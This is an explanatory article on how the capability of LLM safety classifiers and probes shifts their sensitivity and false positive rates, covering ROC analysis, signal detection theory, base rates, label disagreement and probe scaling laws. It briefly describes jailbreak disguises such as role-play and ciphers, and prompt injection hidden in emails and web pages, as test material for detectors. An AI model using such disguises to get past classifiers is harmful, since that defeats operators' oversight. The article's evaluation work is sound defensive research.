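# How model capability affects sensitivity and specificity in safety classifiers

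## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a response or a whole exchange for harm. Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these classifiers alongside the main model to detect requests for bomb recipes, working malware and similar material. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis with the chip company NVIDIA, describes the classifier's job as deciding whether content is safe and, if not, naming the rule it breaks. The operator chooses what happens to a flagged request, which may be blocked or queued for human review. When the biology classifier for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the request goes to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving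 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

A safety classifier can miss a harmful request or flag a harmless one, such as a student's question about how vaccines work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost every biology query. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A more capable classifier might make both errors less often, or it might make one less often and the other more often. An announcement that false alarms have fallen therefore doesn't establish whether the classifier misses fewer harmful requests or more.

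### What goes in and what comes out

The choice of input changes what counts as an error. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, put about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had an AI judge label each of the 41,944 resulting exchanges. The label on the prompt agreed with the label on the exchange only 50.46% of the time, mostly because the models gave safe answers to prompts with a malicious label. If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and the model refuses, a classifier that flags the question is right about the prompt and wrong about the exchange. (Many of the malicious labels in that corpus mark attempts to override a model's instructions, which need not be harmful in themselves, so the gap for plain harm is probably smaller.)

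A classifier can also misjudge a response if it doesn't see the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes users who got a model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless-sounding ones. Anthropic's researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the response in light of that prompt as the main model writes it.

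What comes out is usually a number. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, such as harassment or violence, together with a true-or-false field called "flagged". To get from a number to a decision, someone has to pick a threshold. If s(x) is the score of item x and τ is the threshold, the rule is

flag x if s(x) > τ.

Lowering τ flags more of everything, harmful and safe alike.

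The rule gets more complicated when a classifier produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word) of a response. A single threshold flags a response for any stray spike in the scores, while a rule that requires a long run of high scores misses a harmful answer three words long. *HaloGuard 2.0*, a guard for model responses released in November 2026, flags a response as unsafe if one token scores very high or if two tokens in a row score above a lower threshold. The response then stays flagged, whatever the later scores are. Such a system has several settings in place of a single threshold, and each of them affects both kinds of error.

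### The main kinds of classifier

Most stand-alone classifiers are guard models. A developer takes an existing language model, the base model, and trains it further on labelled examples to answer "safe" or "unsafe". *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard series and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The models have between half a billion and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the training sets with a published size range from 10,500 to 2.8 million examples. A classifier trained the traditional way is not given the written policy behind its labels and has to infer it from the examples, as OpenAI pointed out in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

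Another option is to prompt a general-purpose model with the policy and the content to be classified. Developers can then change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss-safeguard models to reason from whatever policy a developer supplies, but it acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better. Prompting also limits measurement when the model returns only a decision, because without a score there is no threshold to adjust. This happened in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) prompted three of Google's Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

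A linear probe is much smaller than either. While the main model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b come from training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A probe adds little computation because the main model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Yet their probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, at stopping recorded jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's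 safeguards). A classifier's size is a poor guide to its performance here, partly because a probe relies on the processing of the much larger model it is attached to.

### From counts to rates

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful, and a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
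| Safe | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The usual measures all follow from the four inner cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall, true positive rate) | flagged harmful items ÷ all harmful items | 180/200 = 90% |
| Specificity | unflagged safe items ÷ all safe items | 760/800 = 95% |
| False positive rate | flagged safe items ÷ all safe items, or 1 − specificity | 40/800 = 5% |
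| Precision | flagged harmful items ÷ all flagged items | 180/220 = 82% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.86 |

Sensitivity is calculated only from the harmful items in a test, and the false positive rate only from the safe ones, so adding more safe prompts of the same kind would not change either. Precision and F1 are calculated from both, so they change with the share of harmful items in the test.

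Most comparisons of guard models report F1 first, but F1 does not show which kind of error a classifier makes. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 70.45% on prompts and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had 73.14%, but the older model mostly erred by flagging safe content and the newer one by missing unsafe content. Artificial Analysis ranks models by average F1, but for this reason it also plots recall against specificity.

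### One classifier, many operating points

The counts above belong to one threshold. Other thresholds, on the same scores for the same 1,000 prompts, might give this:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 200) | Safe flagged (of 800) | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 140 | 8 | 70% | 1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 40 | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 196 | 160 | 98% | 20% | 55% |

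The rows all describe the same classifier at different thresholds. Each pair of sensitivity and false positive rate is an operating point, and the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots all the operating points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. Medical statisticians use the same plot for diagnostic tests. In *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*, each point stands for a different threshold in the same group of patients. An uninformative test gives a straight diagonal line, while the curve for a good test bends towards the top left corner, where sensitivity is 100% and the false positive rate is zero.

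The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number that does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is 0.5 for a classifier that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Joining the three invented points above with straight lines gives about 0.97. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a safety classifier, it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

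That makes AUROC useful for comparing classifiers whose thresholds differ, but a poor guide to how any of them will behave in use. It gives as much weight to false positive rates between 40% and 50%, where nobody would run a chatbot, as to an equally wide band near zero. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues more generally that averages mask what happens at very low false positive rates. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) gives an example from detectors that use a model's internal activations. For one family of jailbreaks against the model Llama-2, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate increased from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator with a false positive limit of 5% would have caught few of those jailbreaks, even if the detector's AUROC was high.

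A more practical measure is therefore recall at a fixed false positive rate. The tester sets the threshold to keep the false positive rate at or below a stated level and reports the sensitivity. In the invented example, recall at a 1% false positive rate is 70%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports results at 1%, 5% and 10%, on the grounds that benign prompts dominate real traffic. Even 1% is a very loose limit for a large public service.

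### Why small false positive rates matter when harm is rare

If one in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, a million exchanges contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 safe ones. A classifier with 95% sensitivity flags 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges. Even with a false positive rate of only 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 safe ones, so its precision is 95 out of 1,095, or about 9%. Halving the false positive rate to 0.05% reduces the false flags to about 500 and raises precision to about 16%.

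Now try improving the other error instead. Perfect sensitivity, with the false positive rate still at 0.1%, gives 100 correct flags out of 1,100, and precision has barely moved. The reason is plain from the general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out for rare events of any kind:

precision = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

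where p is prevalence (the share of all items that are harmful), TPR is sensitivity and FPR is the false positive rate. When p is very small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless FPR is very small as well. For half of all flags to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one safe exchange in 10,500.

The prevalence here is an assumption, but the false positive rates are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system silently on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. An earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38%. Those figures include correct flags, so they are upper limits on the false positive rates.

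Benchmarks can give a very different impression of precision. On the prompts of Wu and colleagues, 57% of which are unsafe, the guard model PolyGuard-8B flagged 90.42% of unsafe prompts and 9.11% of safe ones, for a precision of about 92%. At the same two rates, precision would fall to about 0.1% in traffic where one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, with about a thousand false flags for every correct one. Precision can also be low when harm is less rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers detectors of AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of cases and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

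Whether low precision is tolerable depends on what a flag does. The first stage of the Anthropic system passed about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, an arrangement called a cascade. A false flag at that stage uses some computing time, but no user notices it.

### What "more capable" can mean

People call a classifier more capable after several different kinds of change. The developer may have started from a larger or better base model, or used training data that is larger, cleaner or closer to the hard cases. The classifier may now write out some reasoning before its verdict; Artificial Analysis tested IBM's Granite Guardian with and without this step. Or the classifier may see more context, such as the prompt as well as the response.

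New releases tend to combine these, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. Wu and colleagues compared two guard models built on Qwen3-8B and found that YuFeng-XGuard, trained on 2.8 million examples, judged responses better than Qwen3Guard, trained on 1.19 million. They call the result "suggestive rather than causal" because data quality, labelling and training details also differed.

Moving the threshold does not make a classifier more capable. Anthropic describes an adjustable "safety margin" for its cybersecurity classifiers, a band of mostly benign requests that they block out of caution. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The biology update of August 2026 is harder to interpret. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out benign uses, retrained it on new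 data, and reported that biology queries now switched to the weaker model about 85% less often. It attributes the drop to the classifier getting better at telling benign requests from risky ones, but its own diagram also shows the boundary moving to let more through. Anthropic gives no figure for sensitivity and says only that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and risky research content. The 85% drop could come from better discrimination, narrower rules, a more lenient boundary, or some mixture.

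So for each kind of added capability, we need to find out whether it moves a classifier along its existing ROC curve or onto a better one. In the 1,000-prompt example, the old version flagged 40 safe prompts at its threshold of 0.5. If a new version flags only 8 safe prompts and catches 140 harmful ones, the developer could have achieved the same result by raising the old version's threshold to 0.9. If the new version still catches 180 harmful prompts, no threshold on the old version would have matched that result.

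## Why both errors can fall together, and when they cannot

A classifier moves onto a better ROC curve when its scores for harmful and safe items overlap less. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this idea from signal detection theory with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. In their example, pressure runs from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either kind of eye, so every cut-off gets some patients wrong, and the doctor needs a better test to reduce both errors.

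The theory applies to any yes-or-no decision based on a score. *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems* (Swets, 1988) used it to compare medical imaging, weather forecasting and materials testing on a single scale of accuracy that does not depend on each system's threshold for a yes.

### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a classifier's scores for safe items follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores for harmful items follow a curve of the same shape around a higher mean, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). This distance d′ is the separation. If the classifier flags everything that scores above a threshold t, then

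sensitivity = Φ(d′ − t)

false positive rate = Φ(−t)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The second formula is the part of the safe curve to the right of t. The first is the same calculation for the harmful curve, which sits d′ further to the right.

The threshold appears in both formulas, with the same sign, so moving it always raises or lowers both rates together. The separation appears only in the first. A larger d′ raises sensitivity at an unchanged false positive rate, and the operator can spend some of that gain on a stricter threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, put it as a rule: the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms is to reduce the overlap. (Their worked example, with d′ = 2 and t = 0.5, is the second row below.)

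| Classifier | d′ | t | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, strict | 2 | 2.33 | 37% | 1% |
| Old, lenient | 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| New, at the old false positive rate | 3 | 2.33 | 75% | 1% |
| New, stricter | 3 | 2.8 | 58% | 0.26% |
| New, lenient | 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 6.7% |

Suppose the old classifier ran at its strict setting, where it flagged 1% of safe items. If the developer sets the new classifier's threshold at 2.8, it catches more harmful items and flags about a quarter as many safe ones. If the developer sets it at 1.5, sensitivity rises to 93% and the false positive rate rises to 6.7%. The old classifier would have had to flag 31% of safe items to catch as much. Anyone who compares only the old strict setting with the new setting of 1.5 will miss this and conclude that the new model gained sensitivity just by flagging more safe items.

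When d′ rises from 2 to 3, both errors fall for any threshold t between 2.33 and 3.33. Below that range, the new classifier flags more safe items than the old one did, and above it, the new classifier misses more harmful ones. The range is as wide as the increase in d′. If an upgrade raises d′ only from 2 to 2.1, the range is 0.1 wide, and a developer who doesn't deliberately set the threshold within it will probably miss it and report that one error fell while the other rose.

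Stanislaw and Todorov describe the same confusion between diagnostic tests for mental disorders, where one test may have more hits than another and more false alarms too. The way out is to calculate the separation from each operating point:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

where z is the inverse of Φ. Swets and colleagues imagine a radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of breast cancer and so finds 80% of cancers with a false positive rate of 20%. Acting on a 2% probability instead finds 95% of cancers and alarms 50% of healthy women. The formula gives 1.68 for the first policy and 1.64 for the second, so the lenient radiologist is hardly any better or worse at reading the evidence. Which policy costs less is a separate matter that depends on the price of each error and on how common the disease is.

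### What shifts the threshold and what shifts the separation

A change that looks like better judgement is often a change in readiness to say yes. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of "reasonable doubt" in the instructions affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

Written instructions seem to do much the same to language models. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under 72 different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and counted each refusal as a flag. These models were deciding whether to answer and were not stand-alone classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same. Besides d′, the study reports the criterion c, which is the distance of the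 threshold from the midpoint between the two curves:

c = t − d′/2

A model with a lower c refuses more readily. On average, c was 0.55 under prompts that told the model to be helpful and 0.30 under prompts that told it to put safety first, and it was lower under the safety prompts for all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Adding explicit rules and a default for doubtful cases also lowered c but barely changed d′, which was 2.36 for the vaguest prompts and 2.41 for the most detailed.

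d′ depended far more on the choice of model than on the choice of prompt. Average d′ ranged from 0.98 for one of the distilled DeepSeek models to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The top figure is uncertain because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each, and only eight of the 28 requests shared by all the models were unsafe.

One change can also affect both the criterion and the separation. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, only shifts the criterion. Across 168,000 trials on factual questions with three models, temperature shifted the criterion and also changed the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. So a setting that sounds like a threshold may also change the separation.

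### When ROC curves cross

If the scores of harmful and innocent requests form two equally wide bell curves, the classifier with the larger d′ has the higher sensitivity at every false positive rate. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal width is a particularly doubtful assumption, and it is easy to doubt for safety classifiers because harmful requests vary so much. Some are blatant and score very high, while others are hidden in a story or a code and score much like innocent ones, which widens the harmful curve in both directions.

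Take two classifiers whose safe scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Classifier A gives harmful items an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Classifier B gives them an average of 3 with a standard deviation of 2. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmful scores, the area under the curve is

AUROC = Φ(μ ÷ √(1 + σ²))

a formula that appears in *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*. It gives 0.92 for A and 0.91 for B. On a leaderboard sorted by AUROC, A would come out just ahead, yet their sensitivities differ widely at most false positive rates.

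| False positive rate | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 48% |
| 1% | 37% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 75% |
| 15.9% | 84% | 84% |
| 30% | 93% | 89% |

B is much better than A at the strict settings a public chatbot needs, because its scores for harmful items are widely spread and many are far above those of any safe item. But the same spread leaves other harmful items with scores far down among the safe ones, so B can catch them only by flagging many safe items too. To catch 95% of harmful items, A would have to flag 36% of the safe ones and B 61%.

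The crossing point follows from the general formula for such curves, which *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* gives as

sensitivity = Φ(a + b × z(false positive rate))

Here a is the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the harmful scores, and b is the standard deviation of the safe scores divided by that of the harmful scores. For A, a = 2 and b = 1; for B, a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. The two sensitivities are equal when 2 + z = 1.5 + 0.5z, which gives z = −1, or a false positive rate of 15.9%.

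The expression inside the brackets is a straight line with slope b, and two lines with different slopes meet exactly once. So under this model, the curves of any two classifiers that differ in b cross once. The crossing matters in practice only if it falls within the range of false positive rates that people would use. If B's harmful scores averaged 4 instead of 3, the curves would cross at a false positive rate of 50%, and B would be better throughout that range.

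Replacing A with B would raise sensitivity by 26 percentage points for an operator with a 1% limit but lower it for one who screens very leniently, so it would be neither a plain improvement nor a move along one curve. Measured curves can also cross, for example when a developer turns on a classifier's reasoning. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* describes a family of curves for which this problem doesn't arise, because the test with the larger total area also has the larger area at low false positive rates. It recommends checking whether two measured curves fit that family. If they don't, the comparison should use the partial area, which covers only a chosen range of false positive rates.

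### Requests that look the same

The two-distribution model sets no upper limit on d′. At d′ = 6, with the threshold halfway between the means, both error rates are about 0.1%. But a score can only reflect information in the classifier's input, and some harmful requests contain nothing that distinguishes them from harmless ones.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to patch a system or from someone who wants to break into it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, points out that a question about the tactics of child predators could come from a predator or from a worried parent, and that Claude usually can't verify who is asking. If two people type the same words, a classifier that reads only those words must give both the same score,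 however capable it is.

Suppose 10% of harmful requests are word for word the same as requests that innocent people also send, and these shared texts make up 1% of safe traffic. A classifier that judges everything else perfectly can allow all the shared texts, for a sensitivity of 90% and no false positives, or flag them all, for a sensitivity of 100% and a false positive rate of 1%. Flagging a random portion of them gives the points in between, and no classifier can do better. The classifier's AUROC would be 0.9995, even though it would miss a tenth of harmful requests at a strict threshold. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, then for each attacker who sends a shared text, about a thousand innocent people send the same one.

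More information about the user can separate such requests even when reading the text more accurately does not help. Under OpenAI's Daybreak programme, security professionals provide identification and details of their work, and approved users get fewer refusals. The programme's rules forbid malicious or unauthorised dual-use activity, so the same command can be allowed for one person and forbidden for another. People can lie about themselves, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks won't prevent all misuse.

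Far more requests are ambiguous. Dual-use requests ask for help that could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and their wording often hints at the purpose, but not reliably. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's model o3 answered the drier version in full and refused the blunter one. An attacker can get past a boundary based on such wording by rewriting the prompt once. The researchers also found intent hard to label even for evaluation, and they report that their own intent classifier tended to label arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

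One approach is to ask whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, instead of asking what the user wants. In a controlled comparison of two otherwise matched models, the one trained this way was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. This gets around part of the limit on judging prompts alone, because a response contains evidence that a prompt lacks. A grey area remains, since someone still has to decide how much detail is too much. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenSafeIntent* that general, non-procedural answers to dual-use prompts were often unsafe, because they could still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point.

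Some errors on dual-use requests are avoidable. *OpenSafeIntent* contains 115 tasks, each in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, with four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt that keep its meaning and ambiguity. Small changes in wording were enough to switch models between safe and unsafe responses. Missing information about the user can't explain why the same model responds safely to one phrasing and unsafely to another, so a more capable model could in principle do better.

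### Labels on which people disagree

To measure sensitivity and specificity, someone has to know which items are harmful. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Any two of the models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. The researchers also examined 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated, and traced the disagreements to different causes. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, when they were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected to replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy did not clearly settle. Some groups of raters also had different priorities about what counts as harm.

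Better instructions can remove much of this disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) presents definitions of harm categories that run to hundreds of lines and include rulings on edge cases. Three people using these definitions were still not unanimous on 30% of test conversations for non-violent crime, 4% for harassment and 2% for hate speech. Three leading language models using the same definitions were not unanimous on 8%, 4% and 1%, respectively. On ordinary ChatGPT conversations, replacing a one-paragraph definition with the full document cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57.

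Even with the long definition, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with the others about ten times as often as the stronger models did. But the models could converge only after someone had decided the edge cases. Their agreement doesn't show that those decisions were right, and a person who would have decided them differently would still disagree with the labels.

A more capable model has no stable boundary to learn when people haven't agreed on where the line is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels, 73% had highlighted largely the same words as their reason, so they saw the same evidence but had different thresholds. None of the models trained on majority labels, on the full spread of labels, or on each rater separately recovered accuracy on the border cases.

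Not all disagreement between labellers sets a hard limit on accuracy. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least a third of the error on a dataset of emotions in text is irreducible, but the estimates varied greatly with the method. For offensiveness, much of the raw disagreement came from careless or inconsistent labelling.

Even simple labelling mistakes limit what a test can show. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, 200 of them harmful, and raters mislabel 5% of each group, calling 10 harmful prompts safe and 40 safe prompts harmful. A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 200 harmful prompts. Measured against these labels, it would appear to catch 190 of the 230 prompts labelled harmful, or 83%, with a false positive rate of 10 in 770, or 1.3%.

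The distortion is much worse when the limit on false positives is strict. With 770 prompts labelled safe, a false positive rate of 0.1% doesn't allow even one false flag, so the tester has to raise the threshold above the highest-scoring of the 10 mislabelled prompts. If the scores of those 10 are scattered at random among the scores of the harmful prompts, an average of only about 17 of the 230 prompts labelled harmful will score above the threshold, and the perfect classifier's measured recall will be under 8%.

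## What a larger base model does to the two error rates

Size is one of the easier properties of a classifier to vary by itself, because developers often release one model design in several sizes with similar training. A researcher can build a classifier on each size and keep the data, the method and the limit on false positives the same.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the predecessor of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, compares classifiers fine-tuned from five sizes of the Claude 3 Sonnet series with the same training settings and amount of data. All of them had to meet the same limits on false positives, and the share of jailbreaks they caught rose consistently with size. The larger classifiers therefore can't have gained sensitivity just by flagging more safe items.

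Among classifiers that judge prompts, the larger ones also had a smaller generalisation gap, which is the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. The unfamiliar set held 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used tricks and text transformations absent from the training data. Classifiers that judge responses did better on this set than on the familiar one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the tricks were new only to the prompt classifiers, and that heavily disguised prompts made the main model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

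The attacks in this experiment all targeted ten questions about chemical weapons, and the models came from one series. The experiment shows the direction of the effect, but predicting the effect for other tasks and models would require a broader one.

### How fast the error falls

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models from five families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. A probe's size means the size of the model whose activations it reads. Their main probe reads every layer at every token, as in Constitutional Classifiers++.

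Wu and Wei built their own datasets because public safety datasets were too easy. On seven of 14 public sets, a probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with only 32 labelled examples, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better. Each of their six datasets has up to a million labelled examples, in pairs that differ only in the few words that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a question about which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless prompt is the same question about stage money. The jailbreak set disguises such pairs in 261 ways, including role-play scripts and simple ciphers. The prompt-injection set hides them in emails, web pages and other material that an AI agent might read. The remaining sets test whether content breaks a given policy clause, whether a statement is true, and whether an assistant has agreed with a false claim (sycophancy).

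The study measures error as E = 1 − AUROC, the chance that a random safe item scores above a random harmful one. With a million labels, the error closely follows a power law:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters, A is the error at one billion, and α sets how steeply the error falls. For true and false statements on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.216), or 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest.

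The next table applies the formula to all six tasks, with Wu and Wei's constants for Qwen2.5.

| Task | α | Error at 0.5 billion | Error at 72 billion | Growth in size that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.41 | 0.072 | 0.009 | 5 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.41 | 0.154 | 0.020 | 5 times |
| True and false statements | 0.22 | 0.171 | 0.058 | 25 times |
| Jailbreak | 0.21 | 0.199 | 0.071 | 28 times |
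| Prompt injection | 0.19 | 0.106 | 0.041 | 39 times |
| Policy violation | 0.16 | 0.145 | 0.064 | 72 times |

The jailbreak set reuses the requests of the general-harm set, so comparing the two shows how much disguising a request raises the error rate. Disguise nearly triples the error rate in the smallest model and multiplies it by almost eight in the largest. Larger models improved much faster at recognising plain harm than disguised harm, which is discouraging for an operator who worries mainly about determined attackers.

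The improvement seems to come from what the larger model computes about the text, rather than from the extra weights that a larger model gives the probe. Replacing a simple probe with a small neural network left AUROC almost unchanged, and error still fell with model size among models with the same number of layers.

Wu and Wei also fitted formulas with an added constant, which represents error that no increase in size would remove. The best-fitting constant was zero on five tasks and at most 0.002 on policy violation, so the gains shrink but don't stop anywhere in this range. However, the two halves of each pair always differ somewhere in their text, so the datasets leave out cases where an attacker and an innocent person type exactly the same request. The results therefore don't show that a large enough model would make no errors on real traffic.

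### Labels can replace some of the size

A developer who can't use a larger model can collect more labels. Wu and Wei's second formula describes the exchange, with D for the number of labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B ÷ (B + D√N)

With no labels, the fraction at the end equals 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As D grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches E(N), the lowest error a model of this size can reach. The constant B depends on the task and the model family and is about 3,400 for true and false statements on Qwen2.5. Labels and size appear together as D√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get equally close to its own lowest error.

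The Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters has a lowest possible error of about 0.095, and the formula puts its error with 10,000 labels at 0.14. To reach 0.13, the developer could collect 14,900 labels for the same model or use 7,230 labels on the model with 14 billion parameters. If compute is estimated as parameters times labels, the larger model needs slightly less, and the measurements confirmed that choice. In 45 such decisions where one option needed at least twice as much compute as the other, choosing by the formulas gave the option with less compute 33 times. Including the price of human labelling would favour larger models more often.

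The exchange breaks down once the smaller model reaches its own limit. This table shows how many labels the Qwen2.5 models needed to bring the measured error down to 0.10:

| Task | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 560,000 | 1,400 | 920 | 460 | 120 |
| Jailbreak | not reached | not reached | not reached | 96,000 | 20,000 |
| Policy violation | not reached | 410,000 | 220,000 | 150,000 | 88,000 |

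On plain harm, a few hundred labels on a mid-sized model did the work of half a million on the smallest. On jailbreaks, a million labels were not enough for any model with 7 billion parameters or fewer. (The label formula is a planning tool and not a precise one. For true and false statements on Qwen2.5 it was off by 0.030 on average, and by 0.115 at worst.)

### Size is a rough proxy for capability

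The benefit of size also depends on the model family. On true and false statements, doubling the model's size cut the error by 24% for Qwen3.5 and 21% for Google's Gemma-4, but by only 14% for Qwen2.5, 11% for OLMo-3 and 7% for Ministral-3. The rates for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are uncertain because the study includes only two sizes of the former and three of the latter.

The families also differ in error at the same model size. By the fitted formulas, a model from the newer Qwen3.5 family with 9 billion parameters has an error of about 0.055, slightly below the 0.058 of a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion, eight times as many.

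More training can lower the error without changing the model's size. Wu and Wei probed saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model from different points in its training. The error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps and 0.111 in the released model. Further training as a chat assistant reduced it to 0.096. Comparing classifiers by parameter count can therefore be misleading when their base models come from different years or developers.

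### What happens at strict false positive limits

An AUROC gain can be converted into changes in the two error rates if the scores for the two classes form bell curves of equal width. In that case AUROC equals Φ(d′ ÷ √2), where d′ is the distance between the curves' means in standard deviations. For true and false statements on Qwen2.5, d′ would rise from about 1.3 in the smallest model to 2.2 in the largest. At a 1% false positive rate, sensitivity would rise from 15% to 47%, so even the largest model, with an AUROC of 0.944, would miss more than half of the targets. At 80% sensitivity, the false positive rate would fall from 33% to 8%.

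Real scores need not follow those curves. Wu and Wei tested strict limits directly by refitting their formulas to the share of targets missed at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. The formulas fitted about as well as they had for AUROC, with typical deviations of 0.022 to 0.058 at the 1% limit. This suggests that misses at a strict limit also fall smoothly as model size and the number of labels grow. But they report no values of α for these fits, so we can't tell how much a doubling raises recall. The close fit at 0.1%, with deviations of 0.011 to 0.033, may be weaker evidence than it looks, because if most probes miss nearly everything at that limit, a formula can fit well just by predicting a miss rate near 100%.

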